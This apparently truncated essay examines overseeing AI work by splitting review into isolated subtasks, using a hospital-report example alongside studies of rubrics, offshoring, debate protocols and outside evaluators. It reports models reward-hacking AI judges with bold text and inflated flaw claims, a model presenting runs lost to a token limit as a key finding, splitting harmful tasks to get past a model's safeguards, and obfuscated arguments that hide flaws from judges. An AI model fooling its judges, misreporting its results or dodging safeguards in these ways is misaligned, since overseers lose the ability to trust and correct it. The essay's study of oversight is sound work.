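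Defenders of rubrics reply that overall impressions vary too much to be fair. In a 1961 study by Paul Diederich and colleagues, 53 readers from several professions sorted 300 student essays into nine grades without set criteria. About a third of the essays received all nine grades, and every essay received at least five. Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics in 2007 and concluded that rubrics can make marking more reliable, especially when they are specific to the topic and come with examples or training. They didn't find that a rubric by itself makes marks more valid, meaning better measures of what the marker cares about.

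Rubrics help markers agree, but Sadler has a good case that they may agree on the wrong grade. The research on formulas gives some reason to distrust markers' sense of hidden quality, since experts who predicted job performance were also confident in their impressions. However, those researchers could check the impressions against how people later performed. An essay usually has no later outcome, so it is hard to show whether a marker has seen real quality or just has a preference.

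### Articles and websites made by crowds

Online labour markets let researchers divide work among strangers who each spend a few minutes on it. The *Knowledge Accelerator* (2016), by Nathan Hahn and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, is probably the most encouraging result. Its system produced articles answering practical questions, such as how to unclog a bathtub drain. Some workers found sources, others picked out useful passages, and others grouped the passages by topic, wrote up a topic or edited it, but nobody held the whole article in mind. Raters generally found the articles at least as useful as leading web pages on the same questions.

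Advice of this kind divides easily, because a section on chemical cleaners hardly depends on the section on plungers. The sources already existed, so workers mostly selected and arranged other people's conclusions. The designers also limited workers' isolation by giving them some context before asking them to act, and by having later workers vote on and improve earlier work.

Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine found less success with work whose parts depend on each other. *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017) follows 22 workers in six online teams that each had to develop a web application by following a fixed sequence of tasks. The sequence helped people see who should do what. But as they built the software, they learned things that required changing earlier steps or the plan itself, and the workflow made those changes difficult. Retelny and colleagues argue that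 adding branches to a workflow wouldn't be enough, because its author can't foresee every change that complex work will need.

Reviewers have an easier job in this respect because the report doesn't change while they read it. But their understanding of it does change. A single reader who found that the cold room holds a week's stock could go back to the price pages with a new question, which twelve reviewers working from fixed questions can't do.

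### Rubrics for AI output

AI developers now use rubrics to grade answers that have no single correct form. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) is a large example, with 5,000 medical conversations and more than 48,000 criteria written by 262 doctors. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A grading model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

points earned ÷ total points available from positive criteria

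A rubric for the hospital's price pages might give 8 points for recalculating the saving with weekly deliveries, 5 for using the contract's price schedule and 3 for stating whether prices include transport. An answer that meets only the last two would score 8 out of 16, or 50%.

The grading model agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other on criteria that several doctors had judged. This is good evidence that a model can check whether an answer meets a stated standard. It doesn't show that the standard covers everything a good answer needs, because the doctors had to choose the criteria first.

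*PaperBench*, also by OpenAI (2025), divides the work further. It tests whether AI agents can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and splits each reproduction into a tree of requirements, with 8,316 individually graded items in all. Each item is small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. On a separate test, the best grading model scored 0.83 out of 1 for agreement with human graders.

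The PaperBench grader answers one small question at a time, but it keeps much of the context. For each item, it receives the paper, the whole rubric and the submitted files most relevant to the item. The papers' original authors also helped write the rubrics, so people with the full context helped decide what to ask.

Writing the rubric can turn a hard judgement into an easy one. *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI on tax work from Surge AI, which sells AI training data, gives an example. Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly answered that either date would let her exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax. It didn't mention that she would lose this tax break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. A reviewer who checks the answer against Anna's question would pass it. Once a tax expert has written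 "mentions the August 2027 deadline" into the rubric, anyone can spot the omission by reading the answer.

The total score can still mislead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether six models could do its staff's work by giving them 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data analysis and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had about as much context as a new employee and one attempt at each task. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items that Epoch would apply to a human employee. Yet *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

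One of the failures shows how separate checks can miss a fault. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who saw only the write-up would find a clear, quantified result, while one who saw only the set-up might not know which conclusion depended on the token limit.

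The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. Epoch removed the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch has partly automated that step.

Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, was a poor guide to how models ranked on this work. In October, GPT-6 Astra had 169 points on the index and Fable 5.1 had 166, but they tied on Epoch's tasks. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two newer models roughly tied on the index, but Fable 5.2 met about 82% of Epoch's standard for employees and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. None of the six models in that test met the full standard. With so few tasks, some of the gap may be luck. The models also preferred their own output to better human work,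 which is worrying if AI models are to be the reviewers.

Grading whole pieces of work is slow, so developers prefer to grade with rubrics and models. Experts took about an hour per question to compare AI and human work for OpenAI's GDPval, according to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*.

### Judging research proposals

Deciding which research is worth doing is among the hardest judgements an overseer of AI research would have to make. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make this judgement for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers in groups of four scored them individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

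Before the discussions, researchers agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time. Among revised judgements made with strong confidence, agreement was 68%. Persuasion within a pair can't fully explain the increase, because Baig and colleagues measured agreement with the other pair, who had discussed the proposals separately. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work. Others arose because somebody had misread the proposal, which an isolated reviewer would have had no chance to discover.

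The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Estimated human agreement on these pairs is 77%. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and most models' scores were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

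Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are all among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. The models may be checking whether each proposal does what was asked, which they do well, instead of judging how much the research matters.

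The human figures also provide a small test of division. The 77% estimate simulates having a different person score each proposal, then comparing the scores. Agreement was 83% when one researcher had scored both proposals. This suggests that seeing both helps a little, but only 50 of the 92 pairs had a researcher who scored both, and those pairs may have been easier.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. But more time doesn't guarantee agreement. In 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent some submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of the papers. When people who read the whole work disagree this often, it is hard to measure how much worse their judgements would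 be if the task were divided.

A proposal is only one part of a research project. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas written by either experts or an AI model. Reviewers in an earlier study had rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts'. After the researchers had spent over 100 hours on each project and written up the results, reviewers' scores, including those for novelty, fell much more for the AI's ideas than for the experts'. Judging the ideas without the results had made the AI's look better than they were.

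Shadow evaluation avoids this by giving the judges as much context as possible. An AI agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. They know the question, the dead ends and their own answer. The method can't be used to supervise research whose answer nobody knows, but it could show how often reviewers with less context misjudge the work.

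### The judgements compared

Tone can be hard to judge from words alone. "Great, another delivery" could be sincere or bitter. In *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent* (2014), Byron Wallace and colleagues had people label Reddit comments as ironic or sincere, and let them ask for the rest of the conversation. People asked for it more often with comments that they labelled ironic.

Division can also hide intent. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that someone can split a harmful task so that a capable, well-guarded model solves the hard but innocent-looking parts and a weaker model without safeguards does the rest. The capable model can't refuse on grounds of harmful intent when its subtasks reveal none. The combination succeeded far more often than either model alone.

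| Judgement | How well it survives | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | Well | In Dey and Collomosse's tests, a small model scored 93% on short claims split into simple facts and 89% on whole claims |
| Local correctness | Well, if the piece is self-contained | All five models that Rodionov and colleagues tested did best on mathematics problems presented alone |
| Compliance with a stated standard | Well | HealthBench's grading model agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other |
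| Estimating a quantity | Mixed | MacGregor and Armstrong found that splitting helped with extreme, uncertain quantities and often hurt with others |
| Weighing importance | Well with known factors and outcomes, otherwise probably badly | Formulas beat experts in Kuncel and colleagues' review, but researchers in TASTE often disagreed until they talked |
| Originality | Probably badly | Reviewers' scores for the AI's ideas fell after they saw the results |
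| Irony and tone | Badly | Wallace and colleagues' readers asked for the conversation |
| Fitness for purpose | Badly | The carmaker's crash models passed their checks with a fine mesh in the wrong place, and maintainers rejected about half of AI code that passed its tests |
| Noticing omissions | Badly, unless someone has listed them | Missing evidence explained eight of the nine false claims that Ought counted as wrongly accepted |
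| Intent | Badly | Jones and colleagues' harmful tasks had innocent parts |
| Consistency across parts | Worst | Checking facts one at a time scored 50.5 on true events in a false order, where 50 is guessing |

The evidence is much stronger for some rows than others. The verdict on originality, for example, rests mainly on one study, which separated ideas from their results but didn't divide the ideas themselves.

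Difficulty doesn't explain which judgements survive division. Some Olympiad problems defeat most mathematicians, yet models solve them best in isolation. A child may catch the irony in a three-word remark after hearing the whole conversation. Similarly, when the economist Alan Blinder rated American occupations in 2009 by how easily firms could move them abroad, the ratings had no correlation with the skill the jobs required.

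People can also read the same verdict as judgements from different rows. The price reviewer's "Correct" is a judgement of local correctness, but the hospital's director may read it as a judgement of fitness for purpose, which the reviewer never made.

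## Giving the context back, and what that costs

The price reviewer's "Correct" would be more useful if the reviewer had known about the cold room. Offshoring firms and AI developers have tried many ways to supply that kind of knowledge. All of them take time or money, and most make the reviewers less independent of each other.

### Shared procedures and visible work

People who have worked together for years need fewer explanations. To learn how this helps at a distance, Srikanth and Puranam interviewed 32 project managers about 60 projects at two large software suppliers, one American and one Indian. People working in one place coordinated mainly by talking, whether or not they had the same employer. When the work was spread across sites, how they coordinated depended heavily on whether they shared an employer.

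| Main way of coordinating between sites or firms | Staff from one firm | Staff from several firms |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit coordination | 18 of 22 projects | 1 of 20 |
| Face-to-face contact | 4 of 22 | 19 of 20 |

Tacit coordination means fitting in with what others are doing without having to discuss it. It often relies on written rules that everyone knows, and it doesn't require tacit knowledge. In the single-firm projects, every site had to follow the same procedures, so programmers knew what their distant colleagues would record and how to read it. They also used shared tools, such as a common store of code that showed everyone's latest changes.

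Coordination problems arose in all nine projects whose sites depended heavily on each other but had no uniform coding procedures. The procedures didn't have to be the best available, as long as everyone used them. In one of the nine projects, American and Brazilian programmers kept misunderstanding each other until a new manager brought key Brazilian staff to the US to agree on a process, and then made the Americans follow it.

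Projects with several firms usually had no common procedures, and nobody had the authority to impose them. One supplier spent four months creating a joint method with its client and training both sides to use it. More often, suppliers put some of their staff in the client's office, where they talked to the client in person and relied on their firm's shared habits to coordinate with colleagues in India. In the one exception, the client had hired many of the supplier's former employees.

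The two suppliers chose which managers to put forward, so the counts don't show how common each method is in the industry. The hospital's director has the authority that those clients and suppliers lacked, and could require all twelve reviewers to list their assumptions about quantities and dates on a standard form. The price reviewer would write "monthly orders", the storage reviewer would write "weekly deliveries", and anyone comparing the lists would see the clash. This takes little work, and reviewers needn't see each other's verdicts. The lists would still omit any assumption that the form doesn't cover and the reviewer doesn't notice making.

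### When to share and when to separate

Sharing information isn't always better than separating the work cleanly. *Efficacy of R&D work in offshore captive centers* (Mani, Srikanth and Bharadwaj, 2014) surveyed 132 foreign-owned research centres in India. A manager at each centre described one important project, including how much effort had gone into modular design, how much information the sites shared, and how well the project met its targets.

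Among projects closely tied to other sites, modular design was associated with better results when the work was routine or mostly covered by written procedures, and with worse results otherwise. Information sharing helped on average, and helped most when the task was new to the centre. Only three of the six effects that Mani and colleagues predicted showed up clearly. For example, they expected sharing to be wasteful on routine work but didn't find that.

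One drug company in the interviews used both approaches. Its Indian team handled routine reports of side effects from trials and sent them in standard-format batches, without access to information about how other sites used them. On new treatments for diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis, the team depended heavily on colleagues elsewhere, and the company invested in communication instead.

By this logic, the hospital could safely isolate whoever recalculates the prices, but not whoever decides whether six deficiencies at an unfamiliar supplier matter. The evidence is limited because the same manager rated both the methods and the results, and a manager whose project went well may remember the communication as better than it was.

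### People who look after the links

Some firms expected their work to be routine enough to separate and found that it wasn't. Manning, Hutzschenreuter and Strathmann (2012), in *Emerging capability or continuous challenge?*, followed a German car-parts supplier, which they call MoTec, through 43 interviews with managers and engineers. MoTec sent mould design to the Czech Republic because an order seemed clear enough to email without follow-up questions. But questions kept coming up "no matter how standardized a task is", the head of research and development said. Photographs didn't fully solve the problem. The German engineers' expectations were also often vague, so the teams abroad had to revise their work several times.

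Local managers began to fix this on their own. One had a mould engineer act as an "interface manager", who worked beside the developer and explained each side's needs to the other. Unlike the carmaker's coordinators, the engineer was an expert in the work. Headquarters then made the role official but left its duties open so each site could adapt it to its own problems.

MoTec also paid for people to meet. A manager in Slovakia who visited Germany at least twice a year said communication was smooth just after a visit, but fell to perhaps 90% of that level after a month and 80% after two. By the third month, some clients seemed to regard the Slovak unit as "just a bunch of computers". MoTec kept a Slovak colleague at its German headquarters for two or three years at a time, and engineers from Malaysia trained there for up to two years.

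Manning and colleagues say these arrangements let MoTec send out work it couldn't fully specify, but they didn't measure how many errors the arrangements prevented. The arrangements also needed constant upkeep, since personal contacts faded and new tasks raised new questions. An overseer could copy the interface manager's role by asking a ward pharmacist who has read the whole report to answer the reviewers' questions. The pharmacist could also tell the director what reviewers keep asking about, but the hospital would again be paying someone to read forty pages.

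### Rewriting claims to stand alone

A less demanding remedy is to put the context into each piece. Decontextualisation means rewriting a statement so that a reader can understand and check it without its surroundings. It is hard to know how much context to add.

*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) uses the example of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. Suppose an AI-written biography credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the checker receives only the name and the medal, it could find a page about a different Ann Jansson and pass the claim. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents that. Including her date of birth and club would add too much, because the checker would also have to confirm those details, and few documents about her contain them.

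They tested several ways of rewriting on 726 claims about people who share a name with someone else. In the table, a "supported" verdict counts as correct only if it rests on a document about the right person.

| Version of the claim | Average words | Correct verdicts | Correct on unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rewritten | 8 | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Light rewriting | 10 | 73.4% | 31.9% |
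| Fuller rewriting | 16 | 76.2% | 33.6% |
| Rewriting that first identifies the ambiguity | 15 | 74.7% | 38.8% |

All three methods helped, but even after the rewriting that worked best for rejecting bad claims, the checker passed about six in ten of those it should have rejected (last column). That should worry an overseer, although the test was deliberately hard, with documents about several people of the same name, and the checker was a small model by today's standards.

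The methods also often added the wrong amount of context. When Gunjal and Durrett examined 25 claims by hand, the last method got the amount right for 52% of them and the other two for 24% or less. In a separate experiment, between 1.7% and 9.6% of rewritten claims contained so much extra detail that an error in it could make the checker reject a correct claim. For example, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim that a particular compilation album came out in 2018. If the evidence doesn't mention that the album is a compilation, the checker may reject the correct date.

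Readers can find it hard to tell from a claim alone whether it has enough context. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, use the example "John Smith supports government regulations". The claim seems complete, but it comes from a podcast about electric vehicles, and a checker without that context might find that Smith opposes regulating healthcare and wrongly call the claim false. A claim about "the court" that halted the Florida recount looks incomplete, yet everyone would look up the same US Supreme Court decision.

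They therefore judge context by its effect on the verdict. They have a model write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, then search for evidence on both versions and compare the results. Across four ways of extracting claims from AI answers, the two versions got different verdicts about 12% to 13% of the time. In another 7% to 10% of cases, both versions passed but the evidence for the shorter one didn't support the longer one. The shorter version may then have passed for the wrong reason. For example, a claim that a politician called Miller is the "architect" of a policy could pass because somebody called Miller designs buildings.

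An overseer could run this comparison on a sample of subtasks to learn which ones need more context. Metropolitansky and Larson's method also puts inferred context in square brackets, so a reviewer knows which words weren't in the original. If the surrounding text doesn't make a sentence's meaning clear, the method doesn't rewrite it. In a fact-checking system that sentence goes unchecked, so an overseer should send it to someone who has the full report.

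Rewriting works best for missing names, dates and conditions. For example, "The hospital will save 8%" could become "The hospital will save 8% [if it orders monthly]". This is an improvement, but the reviewer still wouldn't know that monthly orders don't fit in the cold room, because that fact isn't part of what the sentence means.

### Summaries with a way back

The director could give each reviewer a summary of the other eleven parts. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI ran an early test of long chains of summaries, training a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short sections, then groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the book. People could judge each step without reading the whole book, which was the point of the experiment.

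About 5% of the final summaries were as good as human ones. Many of the others read like a list of events, and some left out important details or missed the wider context. Wu and colleagues pointed out that a detail near the start of a mystery may seem trivial until the ending explains it. Whoever summarises the first chapter has no reason to keep it. Similarly, someone summarising the hospital's storage plan for the other reviewers could easily leave out the size of the cold room. Current models write far better summaries, but a model can't identify which details will matter to a part it hasn't been given.

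Newer systems for managing an AI agent's context are designed to make such omissions reversible. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes a coding agent that stores every message it has sent or received. When its working memory fills up, the system replaces older messages with summaries that include the originals' labels, and the agent can send a sub-agent to open any original. The agent outscored Anthropic's Claude Code on a test of reasoning over long texts, at every length from 32,000 to a million tokens, with both running on Claude Opus 4.6. The test compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the links to the originals contributed.

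Ehrlich and Blackman acknowledge that their system can't guarantee an agent will go back to the originals when it should. The price reviewer would open the storage plan only if something in the summary prompted it to. A mention of "weekly deliveries" might do that, while the phrase "storage arrangements are adequate" would probably discourage it.

Their system also has a rule for delegation. Before a sub-agent passes work to another, it must state what it is handing over and what it will still do itself. If it would keep nothing, the system blocks the handover. The rule is meant to stop endless delegation, and it doesn't apply when an agent divides work among several equals. But an overseer could adopt a similar rule that requires whoever divides a review to name the judgements that no subtask covers. For the hospital report, the director would have to list "whether the parts fit together"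 and decide who will check it.

### Letting reviewers look around

The director could let the reviewers find context themselves instead of choosing it for them, most simply by answering their questions. This takes little effort when they have few questions, and one such as "How often does the supplier deliver?" can alert the director to a link that the report doesn't mention. However, as the Lucent developers found, people don't ask about something that seems clear.

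Another option is to give reviewers overlapping parts, so that they can notice conflicts they didn't already suspect. With twelve parts, twelve reviewers can read four each in an arrangement where at least one reviewer sees both parts of every pair. The first reads parts 1, 2, 5 and 7, the second reads 2, 3, 6 and 8, and each later reviewer's part numbers go up by one, with part 1 following part 12. Alternatively, a thirteenth reviewer could read everything, not only the passages that the other twelve relied on.

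| Arrangement | Parts read in total | Pairs that someone sees | Groups of three that someone sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve isolated reviewers | 12 | 0 of 66 | 0 of 220 |
| Each also reads the next part | 24 | 12 of 66 | 0 of 220 |
| Each reads four parts | 48 | 66 of 66 | 48 of 220 |
| Twelve isolated reviewers and one reader of the whole | 24 | 66 of 66 | 220 of 220 |

One person who reads the whole report covers more than the overlapping reviewers do, with half as much reading. But that person must keep 66 pairs of parts in mind, while each overlapping reviewer has only six, and may not understand both the dosing data and the contract. Overlap also puts four people on every part, so they can catch each other's ordinary mistakes. A single reader is more practical when the parts are long, because someone looking only for conflicts could skim much of the report. If the work is too large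 for one person to read, only the overlapping arrangement is possible, and it takes more effort as the number of parts grows.

A reviewer who sees two conflicting parts together may still miss the conflict. A reviewer given four parts might also check each one less carefully, as the AI models did when Rodionov and colleagues gave them two problems at once.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

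In late 2026, AI companies began giving outside evaluators much more freedom to investigate. An evaluator who sees only what a company publishes is like the hospital's inspection reviewer, who has an accurate quotation but not the file it came from.

In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment risk, METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from its public report. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR still agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. The extra context therefore changed the reasons for METR's overall verdict without changing the verdict, and those reasons will matter when the models become more capable.

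That month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. The stated aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does. According to Dmytro Sizov's report for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), the team has six researchers with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The software suppliers did something similar when they put their own people in a client's office.

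In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, so OpenAI still partly decides what they can examine.

The access to Anthropic made two METR reports possible in November 2026. For one of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators read a private version of the company's August risk report and extensive unpublished data. They agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

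METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that, even with this access, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and left both the evaluators and Anthropic's researchers very uncertain. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing.

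Like the hospital's director, the public hasn't seen the file but now has a verdict from someone who has. That is much better than a verdict from someone who hasn't seen it, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement, and they can't easily check whether working inside the company has influenced it. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. These rules protect METR's freedom to disagree, but they can't ensure that its researchers stay as sceptical after months of talking to Anthropic's staff.

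### What shared context costs

Extra context takes reviewers' attention away from their own parts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many flaws lie between parts. Take the earlier example, in which a fifth of flaws lie between parts, reviewers miss 30% of the others, and 44% go unnoticed overall. Suppose extra context lets reviewers find half of the flaws between parts. They would still do better overall unless the share they miss within their own parts rose above 42.5%:

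0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.425 = 0.44

If only one flaw in twenty lies between parts, the same context does more harm than good once that share rises above about 33%. An overseer who doesn't know how the flaws are distributed could plant a few within parts and a few between them in a test report, then count how many the reviewers find with and without the added context.

Shared context can also spread an error to every reviewer. If the director's summary wrongly states that the supplier has agreed to weekly deliveries at the discounted price, the price, storage and contract reviewers may all accept it, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The danger is greater if the AI system that wrote the report also writes the summary, since it could then influence all twelve reviewers with one misleading sentence. Someone else should write the summary, or the reviewers should at least be able to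 open the original passages.

The reviewers could each record a verdict before reading the summary, which would preserve one opinion that the summary hadn't influenced. But the study of children's X-rays suggests that people who receive context late may not search again for what they missed. The hospital can avoid both problems by keeping the twelve reviewers isolated and adding a separate person to read the whole, but then only that person is looking for flaws in how the parts fit together.

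## Overseeing AI by divided work: the case for and against

Oversight by decomposition is meant for work that nobody could read in full, such as a year of research by thousands of AI agents. The overseer has to rely on judgments about parts of the work.

Dividing oversight into isolated subtasks makes sense only if the factored cognition hypothesis is true. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that people can break any judgement that matters into steps that a reviewer with little time and context gets right. Barnes and Christiano gave a weaker version in *Debate update* (2020). They thought it plausible that for much of what an AI model knows, there is some argument in which a person could understand every step. The argument might be enormously long, and it needn't resemble how the model reached its answer.

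### The case for division

Supporters have much larger trees in mind than anyone has tested. Ought's trees of arguments about film reviews had a handful of steps, while its thought experiment about fast copies had ten thousand workers at the second level. Nobody would have to hire that many people, because models could take their place through iterated amplification. As Elizabeth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), the aim is a single model that gives the answer a huge tree of people would have given. If that works, whether a large enough tree would get the answer right matters much more than the 48 hours Ought's relay programmers spent on four puzzles.

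Supporters also argue that a reviewer who lacks context can ask for it with another subquestion. Ought's designs let people pass along a pointer, a reference to something too large to include in the question. Someone could ask why the hero of a novel crashed his car without anyone having to read the whole novel. The hospital's price reviewer could receive a pointer to the storage plan and ask whether anything in it limits the size of an order.

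That still leaves the problem that nothing prompted Lucent's developers to ask. But the director could have a model check all 66 pairs of parts and all 220 groups of three for conflicts, whether or not anything suggested a conflict. That is only 286 questions, and if 1% of the answers were false alarms, the director would have about three to look into. A report with a hundred parts would need 166,650 questions, which might still be affordable, but nearly 1,700 false alarms would be too many for one person.

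In a debate between AI systems, an opponent has a reason to find the missing context. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI submits a large change to a program, and another objects that a function returns the wrong value. The first cites the documentation of a software library. The second replies that the live system runs a different version of that library. The human judge needs to check only which version is running. At the hospital, a critic could compare the monthly orders with the size of the cold room, and the director would need to read only two sentences.

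Supporters can fairly say that division only has to make each judgement easier than judging the whole, not easy in itself. But the pieces may have to be much easier. Suppose a reviewer of the whole report would be right 70% of the time. If the divided verdict depends on twelve separate judgements all being right, and their errors are independent, each judgement must be right about 97% of the time to match that reviewer.

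Ought itself said it wasn't sure how to divide problems like a hard exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. Someone who reaches that exercise has spent weeks building up concepts and a sense of what tends to work. Workers with fifteen minutes each would have to write all of that down for one another.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano tested debate by having people argue about physics problems in front of human judges. They found ways to prevent several kinds of cheating. For example, a dishonest debater could make claims that were each true but misleading together, so Barnes and Christiano added a question about which answer the claims as a whole supported. But they couldn't prevent what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

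Their simplest example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no factor below a certain point and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to say which, and that could take longer than anyone has.

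Debaters can do the same thing in ordinary logic. To defend a false claim *F*, choose a statement *A* that has an even chance of being true, and make two claims:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Exactly one of these is false, but nobody can tell which without settling *A*. The debater can then split each claim in two in the same way, leaving four claims, one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. A judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding it.

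The judge can't reject all long arguments, because honest ones can look much the same. The trees for two of the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano published had 20 to 30 steps before they were half finished. To side with the honest debater on a single step, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which is probably too much to expect.

The debaters built obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions in the study. Barnes and Christiano hadn't systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws, and other subjects may be less vulnerable. Still, they concluded that people can trust a long argument only if it is small enough that they could find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few. They believe many important decisions have no such argument.

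An obfuscated argument has its flaw inside one step, unlike the clash over the cold room. A reviewer could in principle see the flaw there but will probably miss it. An overseer therefore has to worry about these misses as well as the minimum miss rate set by flaws between parts.

Part of the problem, according to Barnes and Christiano, is that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something they couldn't prove to a layperson in checkable steps. Their confidence relies on concepts and instincts built up through experience. The head pharmacist may have good reason to distrust the salesman but no argument that the director could check.

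### Making the arguer find the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to solve the problem by changing who has to find the flaw. In the older form of debate, the critic has to choose a faulty step to attack and loses if the flaw is too well hidden. In prover-estimator debate, one AI, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's figure is too high or too low. They repeat this on smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one directly. The prover gains or loses according to how far off the estimator was and whether the prover chose the right direction.

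Suppose a dishonest prover makes ten subclaims and knows that one is false, but not which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover also gains nothing on average by saying that 90% is too high. It can gain only by knowing something about the subclaims that the estimator's probabilities don't reflect, so hiding the flaw from everyone no longer helps it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always defend itself this way on average, using an amount of computation bounded in terms of the prover's.

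The drawback is that the estimator can also defeat a true argument by slightly doubting every part of it. Honest provers therefore need stable arguments, in which small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim differs from the truth with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

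Their example is a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 20% chance of being overturned, however the errors cluster. By the same calculation, a hospital report that needs all twelve of its parts to be right has a ρ of 12, and its conclusion could have up to a 60% chance of being wrong.

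An honest prover also has less to gain from unstable arguments. With three levels of subclaims, its guaranteed reward is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/20,736 when ρ is 12. The estimator's work also rises steeply with the number of subclaims in each step, because it must track every combination of answers. The bound on this work includes a factor of 512 for three subclaims and about 69 billion for twelve. To reduce that factor, the director would have to arrange the twelve parts in small nested groups, again deciding which parts belong together.

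If an honest prover can't find a stable argument, the method rejects a true answer but doesn't accept a false one. An overseer would usually prefer that mistake, though a method that rejects most good research wouldn't be much use. No one yet knows how many real questions have stable arguments. The theorem needed repair because the original definition of stability contained an error. Three new co-authors found and corrected the error, and the paper's July 2026 version includes the fix.

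The theorem shows that honesty is the best strategy in this game, but it doesn't show that training will produce honest models. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long passages. The models settled into uninformative answers or exploited the estimator's weaknesses instead of becoming more truthful. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory and how models learn. But their model had only about a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence of how a capable model would do.

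Simpler debates have gone better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind trained models on competition mathematics with another AI as the judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge in every set-up they tried. The judge's scores kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between that peak and the accuracy of a model trained on the correct answers.

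The critic also learned to use bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic, irrefutable flaws to sway the judge. The researchers had to limit how much it could write because accuracy collapsed in early trials without a limit. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate helped only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

### Judgements that remain

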